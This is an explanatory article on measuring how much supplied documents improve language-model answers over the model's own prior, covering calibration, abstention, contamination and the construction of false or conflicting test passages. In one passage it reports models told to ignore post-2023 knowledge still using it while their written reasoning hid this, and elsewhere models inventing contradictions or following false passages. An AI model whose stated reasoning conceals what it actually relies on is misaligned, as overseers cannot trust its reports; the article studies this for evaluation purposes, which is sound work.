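| Stated confidence | Replies | 1 | Barely separates right answers from plausible wrong ones |

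Researchers disagree about which method is best calibrated. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier evidence that sampling often beats stated confidence. Kim and Kang compared token scores with stated confidence and found that changing the prompt reversed which did better in 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. Using the same method in both runs matters more than choosing the better one. Zong and colleagues reported that, on one set of questions, Llama 3 8B had a Brier score of 0.50 by stated confidence and 0.40 by token probabilities. An evaluator who switched from the first method to the second between runs would find a skill of about 0.19 without supplying any documents. For chatbots that don't reveal their probabilities, sampling is usually the safest choice, because it records what the model answers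 and how often.

### Free-form answers and "I don't know"

Free-form answers also need a rule for deciding whether they are correct. Kim and Kang normally counted an answer as correct if it contained the gold answer or the gold answer contained it. Requiring an exact match lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points on average. This requirement probably lowers accuracy more in the run without documents, because a model that has the passage can copy its wording.

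Some evaluators avoid the grouping problem by turning free-form questions into multiple-choice ones. *KScope* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o write two wrong options for each question in two of its datasets. This changes the prior, because a model that guesses at random gets a third of the questions right, and one that couldn't recall an answer may recognize it in the list. That leaves less room for documents to improve accuracy than when a user types the question into a chatbot without options.

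Refusals to answer can distort the reference even more. Zong and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini questions about mostly obscure facts, and it answered 97% of them. When the prompt told it to reply "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered only 29%. Its answers were then more often right, but the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from about 45% to 23%. Llama 3 8B went from answering 96% of questions to 0.2%. If documents raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy to 90%, the same model would show a gain of 45 percentage points over the first prompt's reference and 67 over the second's.

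Zong and colleagues address this by asking the model for its best guess after every "I don't know". With these guesses included, GPT-5 mini answered about 48% of the questions correctly, close to its score under the plain prompt. More than half of its correct answers came after it had first said "I don't know". A prompt can also change how willing a model is to guess without explicitly inviting it to abstain, for example by announcing a penalty for wrong answers.

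Whether to require a guess depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. A forced guess shows what the model can produce from its weights, so it is the better baseline for measuring skill over the prior. A company that wants to know what documents add to its own product should keep the product's usual prompt, including any permission to abstain. It should report refusals separately, because turning a refusal into a correct answer benefits the user in a different way from correcting a false answer.

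### A prior is more than one answer

Suppose two models answer the same three-option question many times. One gives the options 45%, 45% and 10% of the time, and the other gives them 60%, 20% and 20%. Both may return the same top answer in a single run. Entropy, a common measure of how spread out probabilities are, doesn't separate them either, since it is about 1.37 bits for both. Yet one model is torn between two answers and the other has a clear favourite. Xiao and colleagues therefore sort priors into five classes:

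- Consistent correct: one answer clearly leads, and it is the gold answer.
- Conflicting correct: several answers tie for the lead, and the gold answer is among them.
- Absent: no answer leads, or the model mostly fails to give a valid one.
- Conflicting wrong: several answers tie for the lead, and none is the gold answer.
- Consistent wrong: one answer clearly leads, and it is wrong.

They reworded each question 20 ways, collected 100 step-by-step replies at a temperature of 1, and applied a series of statistical tests. The prior counts as absent if significantly more than half of the replies are refusals or otherwise invalid, or if the valid replies can't be distinguished from random guessing. The remaining tests narrow the three options to the top two, then check whether one leads the other. A split of 48, 44 and 8 replies would count as conflicting, and a split of 62, 20 and 18 as consistent.

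The classes partly depend on the number of replies. If 100 replies split 52, 40 and 8, they count as conflicting because a lead of 12 could be due to chance, but the same proportions in 1,000 replies would count as consistent. "Conflicting" can therefore mean that the evaluator hasn't sampled enough replies to identify the most common answer.

Xiao and colleagues tested nine models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The questions came from two medical datasets, Hemonc (comparisons of cancer treatments) and PubMedQA, and two general ones, Natural Questions (Google searches) and HotpotQA. Each model answered about 17,000 questions 100 times with context and 100 times without, for a total of roughly 30 million replies across the nine models, so measuring the prior fully can take a lot of computation.

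Without context, consistent priors were more common than conflicting ones, and when answers conflicted, the gold answer was usually among the most frequent answers. Larger models in each family more often had consistent correct priors. When the researchers added a passage containing evidence for the gold answer, the consistent correct class grew for every model and dataset, most on HotpotQA and least on Hemonc, and the differences between model families narrowed.

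The other four classes must have shrunk in total, but individual classes sometimes grew. The conflicting correct class grew slightly on Hemonc, as did the absent class on PubMedQA. Absent answers also became more common for the Gemma models on Natural Questions. Xiao and colleagues suspect that long passages confused the models into guessing.

Shortening the passage while keeping its facts and the words of the question helped models reach the consistent correct class from every starting class except consistent wrong. For models that started in consistent wrong, naming the source and telling the model to prefer the passage to its own memory was more effective. This suggests that when a model has a firm wrong prior, the prompt needs to establish that the passage is reliable as well as make it easy to read.

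These results come from multiple-choice questions with passages that always supported the gold answer. The prompts differed in their instructions as well as in the passage, since one told the model to answer without external context and the other to answer from the context. Given how much instructions affected Kim and Kang's token scores, the change in instruction may explain some of the shift between classes.

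### Each model's own prior or one common reference

Skill over the prior can put the less accurate of two models first, as the previous section showed. Using one common reference for both models avoids this. Suppose two models answer the same yes/no questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score without documents | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Brier score with documents | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Skill over its own prior | 0.60 | 0.33 |
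| Skill over a common reference of 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

Model A has the higher skill when each model is measured against its own prior, but the more accurate model B ranks ahead when both are measured against 0.25, the score for always saying 50%.

Comparing a model's answers against its own prior shows how much of its error the documents removed. This helps someone decide whether a model needs a search system or whether a change to its prompt helped it use documents. Someone choosing which model to buy can instead compare all the models against a common reference to see which gives the best answers with these documents, but a model then gets credit for what it already knew.

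A common reference can't change the ranking of models that answered the same questions. Write S_A and S_B for the two models' mean Brier scores with documents, and R for the reference. The improvements over the reference are R − S_A and R − S_B. Subtracting one from the other gives

(R − S_A) − (R − S_B) = S_B − S_A

When both models share the reference score R, the model with the lower Brier score always has the higher skill score. R cancels when one improvement is subtracted from the other, and dividing both improvements by the same positive R doesn't change their order. A different common reference changes the size of the skill scores but not their ranking. With a reference of 0.12, A scores 0.17 and B scores 0.33.

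With separate references R_A and R_B, the difference becomes

(R_A − S_A) − (R_B − S_B) = (S_B − S_A) + (R_A − R_B)

The second bracket compares the models without documents, and it can outweigh the first. Here the first is −0.02, which favours B, and the second is +0.13, which favours A, so A comes out 0.11 ahead. Dividing each gain by the model's own reference doesn't solve this, as the skills of 0.60 and 0.33 show.

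A common reference does change rankings when models have answered different questions, and that can be useful. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes the adjusted Brier score that ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasting, used for its leaderboard until March 2026. The adjustment subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty, which for prediction-market questions is the squared error of the market price. Suppose one model scores 0.10 on questions where the market scored 0.08, and another scores 0.15 on questions where the market scored 0.20. The first has the better raw score, but the second ranks higher after the adjustment because only it beat the market. If both had answered the same questions, the adjustment would have subtracted the same amount from each score and left their ranking unchanged.

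### Test questions the model saw in training

Model B's stronger prior may come from wider knowledge or from contamination, which means that B saw the test questions and their answers in its training data. Suppose contamination lowers a model's Brier score without documents from 0.24 to 0.12, while its score with documents stays at 0.08. Skill over the prior falls from 0.67 to 0.33, although the model reads documents as well as before. The lower figure is correct for this test, because the documents did add less, but it is a poor guide to how much documents would help with material the model has not seen, such as a new contract or next week's news. If skill is measured against a common reference instead, contamination raises it whenever memorized answers improve the score with documents.

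Telling a model to ignore what it has memorized only partly works. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 questions about events, some settled before all the models' knowledge cutoffs and some after. The models did much better on the earlier events. An instruction to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of this gap overall, 91% for business questions and 33% for politics. The models' written reasoning rarely mentioned anything after 2023, so reading it wouldn't have revealed that they were still using later knowledge.

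Li and colleagues have good evidence that the later questions were not simply harder. Human forecasters' early predictions had Brier scores of 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, while the models averaged 0.11 and 0.24. On questions settled in the last quarter of 2024, GPT-5.1, with a reported cutoff of September 2024, scored 0.204, while DeepSeek-V3.2, which has a later cutoff, scored 0.136. On events after both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 did slightly better than DeepSeek-V3.2.

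Questions about events after the cutoff are a better solution, and some datasets consist entirely of them. For each model, *WorldReasoner* (2026) drops questions that opened before that model's cutoff. It also treats performance without evidence as the cleanest test for leaked knowledge. If a model's accuracy without documents drops sharply for events after its cutoff, its scores on earlier events probably included memorized answers.

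The model will still have a prior about these events. When Li and colleagues asked whether a country would sign the Artemis Accords, an agreement on space exploration, in June 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 0.67, based on a past rate of about one signing a month. No country signed, but a reference forecast should contain this kind of estimate from past rates. A model with a later cutoff may also have a better prior because its training data includes more recent background, even if the data doesn't include the outcome.

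Reported cutoffs aren't reliable. *OracleProto* (2026) cites evidence that a model's effective cutoff varies by topic and source. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Paleka, Goel and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a reported cutoff of October 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date for a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. They concede that it may have guessed, since the press was already discussing a visit in October. They recommend the model's release date as a safer limit, because developers rarely change the weights of a released version. But a company can still add newer facts through the hidden instructions its chatbot receives with every question.

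The choice of questions can also give away the answers. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2021 question, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if an evaluator in 2025 already has the answer, it must be "no". A model that can work out the test date can therefore answer correctly without memory or documents. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and 10% in another, had this flaw. They recommend using a question only if every possible answer could already have been confirmed by the time of the test.

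## Choosing and constructing the documents

A model given documents can score low because the search system found nothing useful, because the model missed the answer in a long input, or because it relied on its prior. A single run can't separate these explanations, so evaluators use matched conditions that differ only in the documents.

Suppose a tenant asks a model how much notice a lease requires. The lease says 45 days, while the model's prior is the customary 30. A full test could use seven conditions:

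| Documents supplied | In the lease example | What the evaluator learns | What stays unknown without this condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The question only | The model's prior | Whether documents add anything |
| Gold evidence alone | The clause that says 45 days | How well the model does with the best evidence | Whether a low score is due to the search or the model |
| Gold evidence in a long input | The whole lease | How much the surrounding text lowers the score | Whether good results on short passages carry over to real files |
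| Relevant but insufficient | A clause that says notice must be in writing | Whether the model abstains, guesses or uses its prior | Whether a correct answer needed the decisive passage |
| Irrelevant | A page from a cookbook | What extra text of any kind does to the answers | Whether a change came from the evidence or just from longer input |
| Wrong | The clause altered to say 90 days | Whether the model follows a false document | Whether the model can resist a false document |
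| Right and wrong together | Both versions of the clause | Which version the model picks, or whether it reports both | How the model handles sources that disagree |

An evaluator who can run only three conditions should usually choose no documents, the gold evidence and a wrong document. The wrong document matters most when the model's prior is already correct, because the gold evidence then agrees with the prior and can't create a knowledge conflict.

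### Long, insufficient and irrelevant documents

A test that supplies only the gold evidence can overstate how well a model will do with real files. In one case from *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), a model could still find the evidence in a long input, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than with a short one. Performance dropped even when the evidence came immediately before the question, so the distance between them can't be the whole explanation. The paper's proposed remedy is to have the model recite the evidence and then answer from a new, shorter prompt.

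Documents on the right topic often don't contain the answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a document sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, even a false one. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The document becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. This definition doesn't require a gold answer, so a model can apply it to any question and document. Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult examples.

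The models that Joren and colleagues tested still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the documents were insufficient. Much of this accuracy came from the models' priors and some from lucky guesses on yes/no questions, but the documents also helped. One question asked which role the star of the film *Claudine's Return* had played in a television series. The documents named actresses but not their roles in the series, so the model had to supply the role from memory. Such an answer draws on both the documents and the prior, so an evaluator would be wrong to credit it entirely to either.

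Insufficient documents can also be used to test whether a model abstains when it should. When documents were supplied, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 19%. Some of the extra answers were correct, but when the documents were insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

A run with an irrelevant document can't replace the run without documents, even though neither supplies evidence, because irrelevant text can hide a prior that the model has. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) kept only questions on which a model had a firm prior, then supplied a single irrelevant passage. Llama 2 7B gave its earlier answer only 6% of the time and an irrelevant answer 92% of the time. ChatGPT gave its earlier answer 10% of the time and said it was uncertain 72% of the time. An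 evaluator therefore needs a run without documents to measure the prior and a run with irrelevant text to measure the effect of extra input.

### Swapping a name in a real passage

Wrong documents are the hardest to construct, and how researchers make them can determine the result. Most of the studies in this and the next two subsections tested models released before 2025, so their rates are out of date, but they still show how the same models behaved with different documents.

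The simplest method is to take a real passage and replace the answer. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) used software to find questions whose answer was a person, place, organization, date or number, then replaced every mention of that answer in the passage. A sentence about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917 became one about declaring war on Taiwan, but the model still answered "Germany" when asked whom the US fought in the First World War.

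They made four kinds of replacement. In a passage about Saint Peter guarding the gates of heaven, the new guard could be:

- Simon Peter, another name for the same person
- Mary Quant, a person taken from another answer in the dataset
- John Wayne, a person chosen for how often people view his Wikipedia page
- the United Nations, which isn't a person at all

Replacing a person's name with another name for the same person is a useful control because it doesn't change the facts. Even so, after this change, models that had answered correctly from the original passage gave neither name at least 15% of the time. Some of the change in answers in the other tests may therefore come from the editing rather than from the conflict between the passage and the model's priors.

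The main models were versions of T5, an early language model, which the researchers trained to answer questions from a retrieved passage. After a swap within the same category, a model trained on Google search questions rarely gave the new answer more than half the time. It went back to the original answer up to 20% of the time, and a model trained on news questions did so up to 75% of the time. Longpre and colleagues summarize this with a memorization ratio:

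M = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

If a model gives the original answer 20 times, the substitute 50 times and something else 30 times, M is 20/70, or 0.29. M leaves out the 30 other answers, so it should appear alongside the full counts. On questions that appeared in the training data, or whose answers did, M rose from below 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

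The models' reliance on memory came partly from their training. The researchers had trained each one with a single retrieved passage per question, and the less often those passages contained the answer, the more the model later relied on memory. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found that a model trained with many passages per question seldom gave memorized answers, with memorization ratios below 3.6% on one dataset and 8.5% on another.

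Name swaps are easy to make, but they often leave text that doesn't fit. Human graders judged 84% of the same-category swaps fluent, compared with 98% of the originals. They picked out the intended answer in 82% of the swapped passages, compared with 91% of the originals. So when a model doesn't give the new answer, it may be relying on memory, or the passage may no longer make sense.

### Having a model write the false passage

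Xie and colleagues tested whether the clumsy text was the problem. They first asked a model a question without documents and had it write the background behind its answer. They then chose a different answer and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting it. In one passage, ChatGPT argued that Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France, citing a government website and the royal palace. They used a separate program to check that each passage supported its answer. Finally, they showed the model its own background passage and dropped the question if its answer changed.

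They tested eight models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2, with both kinds of wrong document. The models often kept to their priors when the documents had swapped names. One swapped passage described London as the capital of the USA and home of the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." The same models mostly changed their answers when given the coherent false passages. When two coherent passages contradicted the prior, ChatGPT's memorization ratio on one dataset was 3.7% and GPT-4's was 8.9%.

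When the models saw one passage for their prior and one against it, ChatGPT's ratio rose to 43% and GPT-4's to 65%. Depending on the documents, an evaluator could have called GPT-4 stubborn, gullible or biased towards its prior. The conclusion that it was biased is the weakest, because each model had written the passage supporting its prior, and GPT-4 may have preferred that passage partly for its style. The sample also contains only firm priors, so it can't show what happens when a model is unsure.

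Su, Zhang and colleagues, in *CONFLICTBANK*, used the same approach on a much larger scale. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had Llama 3 70B write passages in the style of an encyclopedia, a book or a news report. After filtering, they had about 7.5 million pairs of claims and passages and 553,000 questions. For the question of which award Anne Hathaway received, the passage for her real career says an Emmy. The conflicting passages all say a Hugo, a science fiction prize, but for different reasons:

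- Misinformation: a news story falsely reports that the actress won it for a novel.
- Change over time: a book says that she wins it in 2033.
- Shared name: an encyclopedia entry describes a different Anne Hathaway, a novelist.

Twelve models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters mostly followed a conflicting passage when it was the only passage supplied. Llama 2 70B's memorization ratio was 9.5% for misinformation, 7.8% for changes over time and 3.7% for shared names. When a passage supporting the memorized answer was added, every model's ratio rose above 50%.

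Su and colleagues conclude that changes over time and shared names confuse models more than plain falsehoods do. But a model that answers "Hugo" after reading about the novelist may have understood the passage, since the question could refer to more than one Anne Hathaway. When the researchers added a year or a description to the questions, Llama 3 70B's ratio with two passages fell from about 68% to 8%. The model gave the answer in the conflicting passage, which was what the more precise questions called for. The drop is good evidence that the model could tell the passages apart, but it only weakly supports the conclusion that the model had been confused.

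False passages also differ in how believable they are. In *What Is Seen Cannot Be Unseen*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) took facts that a model consistently accepted and paired them with plausible and implausible contradictions. If a model believed that debris from an asteroid impact had carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible alternative was the gravity of Mars and the implausible one was a dance party. The three models they tested, each with about 7 billion parameters, were less accurate with implausible passages, even when the prompt told them to use only the passage. However, the plausible passages came from existing datasets, while a model had rewritten the implausible ones, so the two sets may differ in more than plausibility. (Errors in numbers are easier to grade, and a later section describes a test that does so.)

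### Using real pages that are wrong or disputed

Evaluators can use outdated web pages as documents with wrong information, such as an old page that names Francis as Pope. Real pages avoid the oddities of edited and generated text, but evaluators can't control what the pages contain.

*A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) introduces DRUID, a dataset built from 1,329 claims that human fact-checkers had assessed. Each claim is paired with the fact-checker's summary and with the best passages from Google and Bing, giving 5,490 pairs of claim and evidence. Paid annotators marked whether each passage supported the claim, refuted it or did neither. About half of the automatically retrieved passages had no clear position or not enough information, a problem that synthetic datasets leave out by design.

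The DRUID paper tested Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B with and without each passage and compared the results with those on two synthetic datasets, CounterFact and ConflictQA. CounterFact changes a single fact in a template sentence, such as a man's citizenship from Singapore to Pakistan. ConflictQA is by Xie and colleagues. Llama's prior conflicted with 97% of the supporting passages in CounterFact, 71% of the refuting passages in ConflictQA and 58% of the supporting passages in DRUID. Conflicts are still common in DRUID, but ordinary searches should produce fewer, because the 58% leaves out the many passages with no clear position and fact-checkers tend to pick claims that are in doubt.

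On the synthetic datasets, refuting passages often pushed the models' probabilities away from the position in the passage, which Hagström and colleagues call context-repulsion. They rarely saw this with the real passages in DRUID, where supporting passages also had less influence than in the synthetic data. Tests on synthetic documents can therefore overstate both how much a model resists supplied evidence and how much it follows it in real use. DRUID is less helpful for finding out why a model follows or resists a passage, because a real passage's length, source, wording and date all vary together. No single passage property that the researchers measured was a good predictor of whether a model would follow the passage.

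Wikipedia supplies real disagreements, because its editors tag articles that contradict themselves or each other. For *WikiContradict*, Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024) checked 261 of these tags, confirmed 130 and wrote 253 questions, each with two conflicting passages. Some conflicts are obvious, as when one passage says that three monks know the recipe for Chartreuse liqueur and the other says two. In 36% of cases, the reader has to infer the conflict. For example, one passage gives the number of survivors of the Lusitania's sinking, while the other gives 1,959 people aboard and 1,195 dead, which implies a different number.

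Human graders assessed five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, on 48 of these questions. When shown only one of the passages, the models gave its answer 83% to 98% of the time. When shown both, they properly reported the disagreement only 2% to 10% of the time, and usually gave just one of the answers. A prompt that told them to consider contradictions raised GPT-4's score only from 6% to 10%, but raised Llama 3 70B's from 10% to 44%. With that prompt, Llama 3 70B scored 60% on obvious conflicts and 18% on those that required reasoning.

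When the prompt asked directly whether the passages contradicted each other, GPT-4 did much better, identifying about 88% of the conflicts. But when Hou and colleagues edited the passages so that they agreed, GPT-4 recognized only 44% of the pairs as consistent and made up contradictions in the rest. Much of the 88% came from a tendency to say yes, which would have been missed without the edited pairs. A test with conflicting documents therefore needs a matching set without conflicts.

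Disputed pages are hard to include in a skill score because neither answer is the gold answer. Evaluators can score whether the model reports both answers, but measuring skill over the prior requires documents with a settled answer.

### FutureBench: questions newer than the model

Even a well-made document gives ambiguous results if the model already knows the answer. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) addresses this with questions about dated news events, adding new events as models' knowledge cutoffs advance. Each question comes with three passages of similar length, all written by Gemini 3 Flash in the same news style. One supports the gold answer, one supports a false answer, and one contains neither answer.

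The current version has 1,827 questions about events from January 2020 to April 2024 and 1,802 about events from November 2024 to April 2026. The older events precede the reported cutoffs of the models tested on them, and the newer ones follow the cutoffs of all six models. When a future model's cutoff falls after the newer events, evaluators can rerun those questions with the same passages to see what changes once the model may know the answers, and write a new set about later events. Lai and Huang recommend reporting results for the two sets separately because the sets may differ in difficulty.

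An event's date doesn't guarantee that the model lacks the answer. One question, drawn from an event in April 2026, asks what office Justin Fairfax held in Virginia between 2018 and 2022. Lai and Huang therefore also ask each model every question without a passage. This gives the following results, where each cell shows older events first and newer events second:

| Model | Correct without a passage | Gives the false passage's answer, neutral prompt | Gives the false passage's answer, checking prompt |
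|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% / 1% | 80% / 93% | 87% / 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 53% / 2% | 81% / 89% | 87% / 77% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60% / 5% | 82% / 94% | 92% / 94% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78% / 5% | 43% / 92% | 75% / 91% |
| o4-mini | 62% / 10% | 34% / 81% | 87% / 94% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not tested / 2% | not tested / 72% | not tested / 61% |

The neutral prompt let the model use both the passage and its own knowledge. With this prompt, GPT-5.1 gave the false answer for 43% of older events and 92% of newer ones. It had almost no knowledge with which to challenge the passages about newer events, so the 92% doesn't show poor judgement. True passages also helped more when the model knew less. They raised GPT-5.1's accuracy from 78% to 92% on older events and from 5% to 87% on newer ones, although the prompts with and without passages also differed. When the passages lacked the answer, GPT-5.1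 abstained on only 5% of older questions but 60% of newer ones, as one would expect if it was answering from memory.

The checking prompt told the model to verify that the passage was trustworthy, but also to treat it as the primary basis for the answer. On older events, the prompt made every model more likely to give the false answer. o4-mini switched to the false answer on 976 questions and away from it on six. A coherent false passage can pass a check for relevance and consistency. The prompt also lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages from 92% to 62%, mostly because the model abstained.

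To find out which instruction was responsible, Lai and Huang gave five models 902 of the newer questions with a prompt that put the passage first but didn't ask for a check. All five gave the false answer more often than with the neutral prompt, and adding the check partly reversed this. The instruction to put the passage first seems to have caused the increase, although the prompts also differed in other wording. On older events, a prompt that warned of misleading passages and put the model's own knowledge first recovered 82% to 99% of the correct answers lost with the checking prompt. It changed accuracy with true passages by less than one percentage point. On the newer questions, where only o4-mini was tested, it reduced false answers from 82% with the neutral prompt to 75%, but lowered accuracy with true passages by 2.5 points.

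All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates may not hold for newer ones. Gemini 3 Flash also judged the answers, and no human reviewed its judgements. GPT-5.1 agreed with 92% of a sample of 200 judgements.

### Checks before running the test

Each document has to support the answer the evaluator intends. Lai and Huang used software to confirm that the true passage contained the gold answer, that the false one contained only the false answer, and that the insufficient one contained neither. This catches gross errors, but a passage can mention an answer without supporting it, or imply one without naming it. Joren and colleagues found that searching for the gold answer identified sufficient documents with 81% accuracy, compared with 93% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Evaluators can also use a program that tests whether one text implies another. The one Xie and colleagues used was right on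 99% of 200 examples they checked by hand.

The wording of a passage shouldn't reveal whether it is true. If the true passages come from Wikipedia and a model writes the false ones, a difference in the tested model's answers may be due to style. The same writer should produce both, with the same instructions. To check for clues in the wording, an evaluator can show another model the passages without the questions and ask it to sort the true from the false. The passages should concern events after that model's training cutoff, so that it can't use its own knowledge. If it does much better than chance, the wording reveals which passages are true.

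Length is easiest to control in short documents. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026), which includes an experiment on how models explain where their answers came from, used seven one-sentence documents for each of 155 facts: one true, two false, two about other facts and two neutral, such as a remark about melting snow. All seven had the same number of tokens, so the question always began at the same position. Two documents of the same kind are also useful in an ordinary evaluation, because they show how much answers vary within a condition. The difference in answers between true and false documents should be larger than that variation.

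When a test supplies two documents, their order can matter more than their content. In the experiments by Su and colleagues, Llama 2 70B had a memorization ratio of 93% when the passage supporting its prior came last and 39% when the conflicting passage came last. Hou and colleagues found no such effect in the five models they tested, so evaluators can't apply the same correction to every model. They should run both orders and report each result as well as the average. For long inputs, they should also test the gold evidence at several positions.

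Finally, the question and gold answer must stay the same in every condition. Longpre and colleagues changed the gold answer along with the passage, so "Taiwan" counted as correct. That is reasonable for measuring context faithfulness, but it would invalidate a measurement of skill over the prior. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly without documents, then gives the false answer from the passage on 50 of them when shown false passages. Its accuracy against the true answers falls from 80% to at most 50%, but scoring against the false answers would show a rise from about 0% to 50%, as if the false passages had helped.

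If a passage fails any of these checks, the evaluator should rewrite it or drop the question from every condition.

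## Computing the gain and the share of the possible gain

When the evaluator combines the scores from all conditions into a single figure, the order of the steps affects the result. In the four-question example, computing the skill over the prior from the mean Brier scores (0.325 without documents and 0.216 with them) gives 0.34, while computing it for each question and then averaging gives 0.59.

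### Average first, then divide

| Question | Brier without | Brier with | Skill on this question | Share of all error without documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0025 | 0.75 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.1600 | 0.0100 | 0.94 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.4900 | 0.0400 | 0.92 | 38% |
| 4 | 0.6400 | 0.8100 | −0.27 | 49% |

Write r for a question's penalty without documents and f for its penalty with them. Then

1 − Σf / Σr = Σ (r / Σr) × (1 − f / r)

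The left side is the pooled skill, 0.34. The right side averages the four separate skills, weighting each question by its error without documents. The figure of 0.59 weights all four questions equally, so question 4, which had half of the error without documents and got worse with them, counts for only a quarter of the average.

Equal weighting is also unstable. If the document for question 1 had modestly lowered the probability of the correct answer, from 0.90 to 0.80, the skill on that question would be −3. The average of the four skills would fall from 0.59 to −0.35, while the pooled skill would fall only from 0.34 to 0.31.

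Physics teachers have the same choice when they measure what a course taught. Hake, in *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort*, defines the gain by class averages, but *Best Practices for Administering Concept Inventories* (2014) notes that many researchers average the students' individual gains instead. A student who gets full marks before the course and loses a point afterwards has an individual gain of minus infinity, and *From Intuition to Understanding* (2025) uses class averages to avoid this problem. *Dynamic Models of Learning and Education Measurement* (2007) derives the identity above for students, showing that the class's gain is an average of individual gains, weighted by how much each student had left to learn.

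Taking the median of the separate skills doesn't solve the problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) points out that a program could score zero on nearly half of its tasks without changing its median. In the four-question example, the median is 0.83, and it would stay 0.83 no matter how badly the document for question 4 misled the model.

If a run crashes on a question in one condition, the evaluator should repeat it or drop the question from every condition before pooling.

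### Corrected and spoiled answers

A correctly pooled gain can be positive even when documents make many answers worse. *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* found a positive average gain on all three of its datasets, but on HotpotQA, documents made the answers worse for more than 30% of the questions.

The simplest remedy is to split the questions by whether the prior was right. Documents can correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one, and the change in accuracy is the number corrected minus the number spoiled, divided by the number of questions. In the example, the prior was right on questions 1 and 2, where the skill was 0.93, and wrong on questions 3 and 4, where it was 0.25. The documents corrected one answer and spoiled none.

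Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, gave open models passages that contained the answer, with and without one of the model's own earlier wrong answers in the conversation. Over 285 questions, including the wrong answer caused Qwen3.5 to lose 10 correct answers and gain 10 others, a net change of zero. Over 523 questions, Nemotron lost 102 and gained 18. This experiment varied the conversation and kept the passages fixed, but gains and losses are counted the same way.

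Corrections should be counted as a share of the answers a model gets wrong without the evidence, and spoiled answers as a share of those it gets right. *Not One Belief* (2026) did roughly this with four models, adding one retrieved sentence to each question. Sentences that contained the answer corrected 90 of 111 wrong answers, while those that didn't corrected 20 of 330. Sentences without the answer also lowered accuracy on questions the models had been getting right, from 100% to 78% for two models, 65% for another and 30% for the last. If a model already knows 80% of the answers, spoiling 22% of those lowers its accuracy by about 18 points, while correcting 6% of the rest raises it by about one.

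The total can therefore be negative. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on 37 questions about well-known subjects. The model was right 83.7% of the time without documents and 77.6% with retrieved ones, a skill of −0.37. Asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" without documents and "Not enough information" with them. The prompt had told it to answer only from the passages, which partly explains the drop.

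Some answers change even when the documents have no effect. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right each time it answers any of 100 questions. Without documents, it gets about 50 right. If it answers again with useless documents, about 25 of its 50 wrong answers become right and about 25 of its right answers become wrong. An evaluator who looked only at the questions the model first got wrong would conclude that the documents had fixed half of its mistakes. To avoid this, the evaluator can collect two sets of replies without documents, using one to sort the questions by whether the model got them right and the other as the reference for computing the gain. Comparing the two sets also shows how many answers chance alone corrects or spoils.

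If the changes are only noise, an answer that changes is equally likely to be corrected or spoiled. McNemar's test calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. In an earlier version of Fasolino's study, a condition that should have contained only clean passages had 14 spoiled answers and one corrected. Noise would produce a split that uneven about once in a thousand tries (somewhat more often here, because some questions appeared more than once). A reviewer asked for an explanation, and the code turned out to be unable to set the number of corrupted passages to zero. When Fasolino reran the comparison with identical prompts, one answer was spoiled and none corrected.

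### The recovered fraction

Skill over the prior compares the model with a perfect forecast, which may be out of reach even with the best documents. The gold evidence gives a more realistic target. Suppose that, with the gold evidence alone, the model gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70. Its mean Brier score is then 0.026, and

Recovered fraction = (0.325 − 0.216) / (0.325 − 0.026) = 0.37

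The full documents produced 37% of the gain that the gold evidence could produce. This share equals the skill with the full documents (0.34) divided by the skill with the gold evidence (0.92).

Nearly all the loss comes from question 4, where the gold evidence raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.70 but the full documents lower it to 0.10. On the other three questions, the model recovered 94% of the possible gain.

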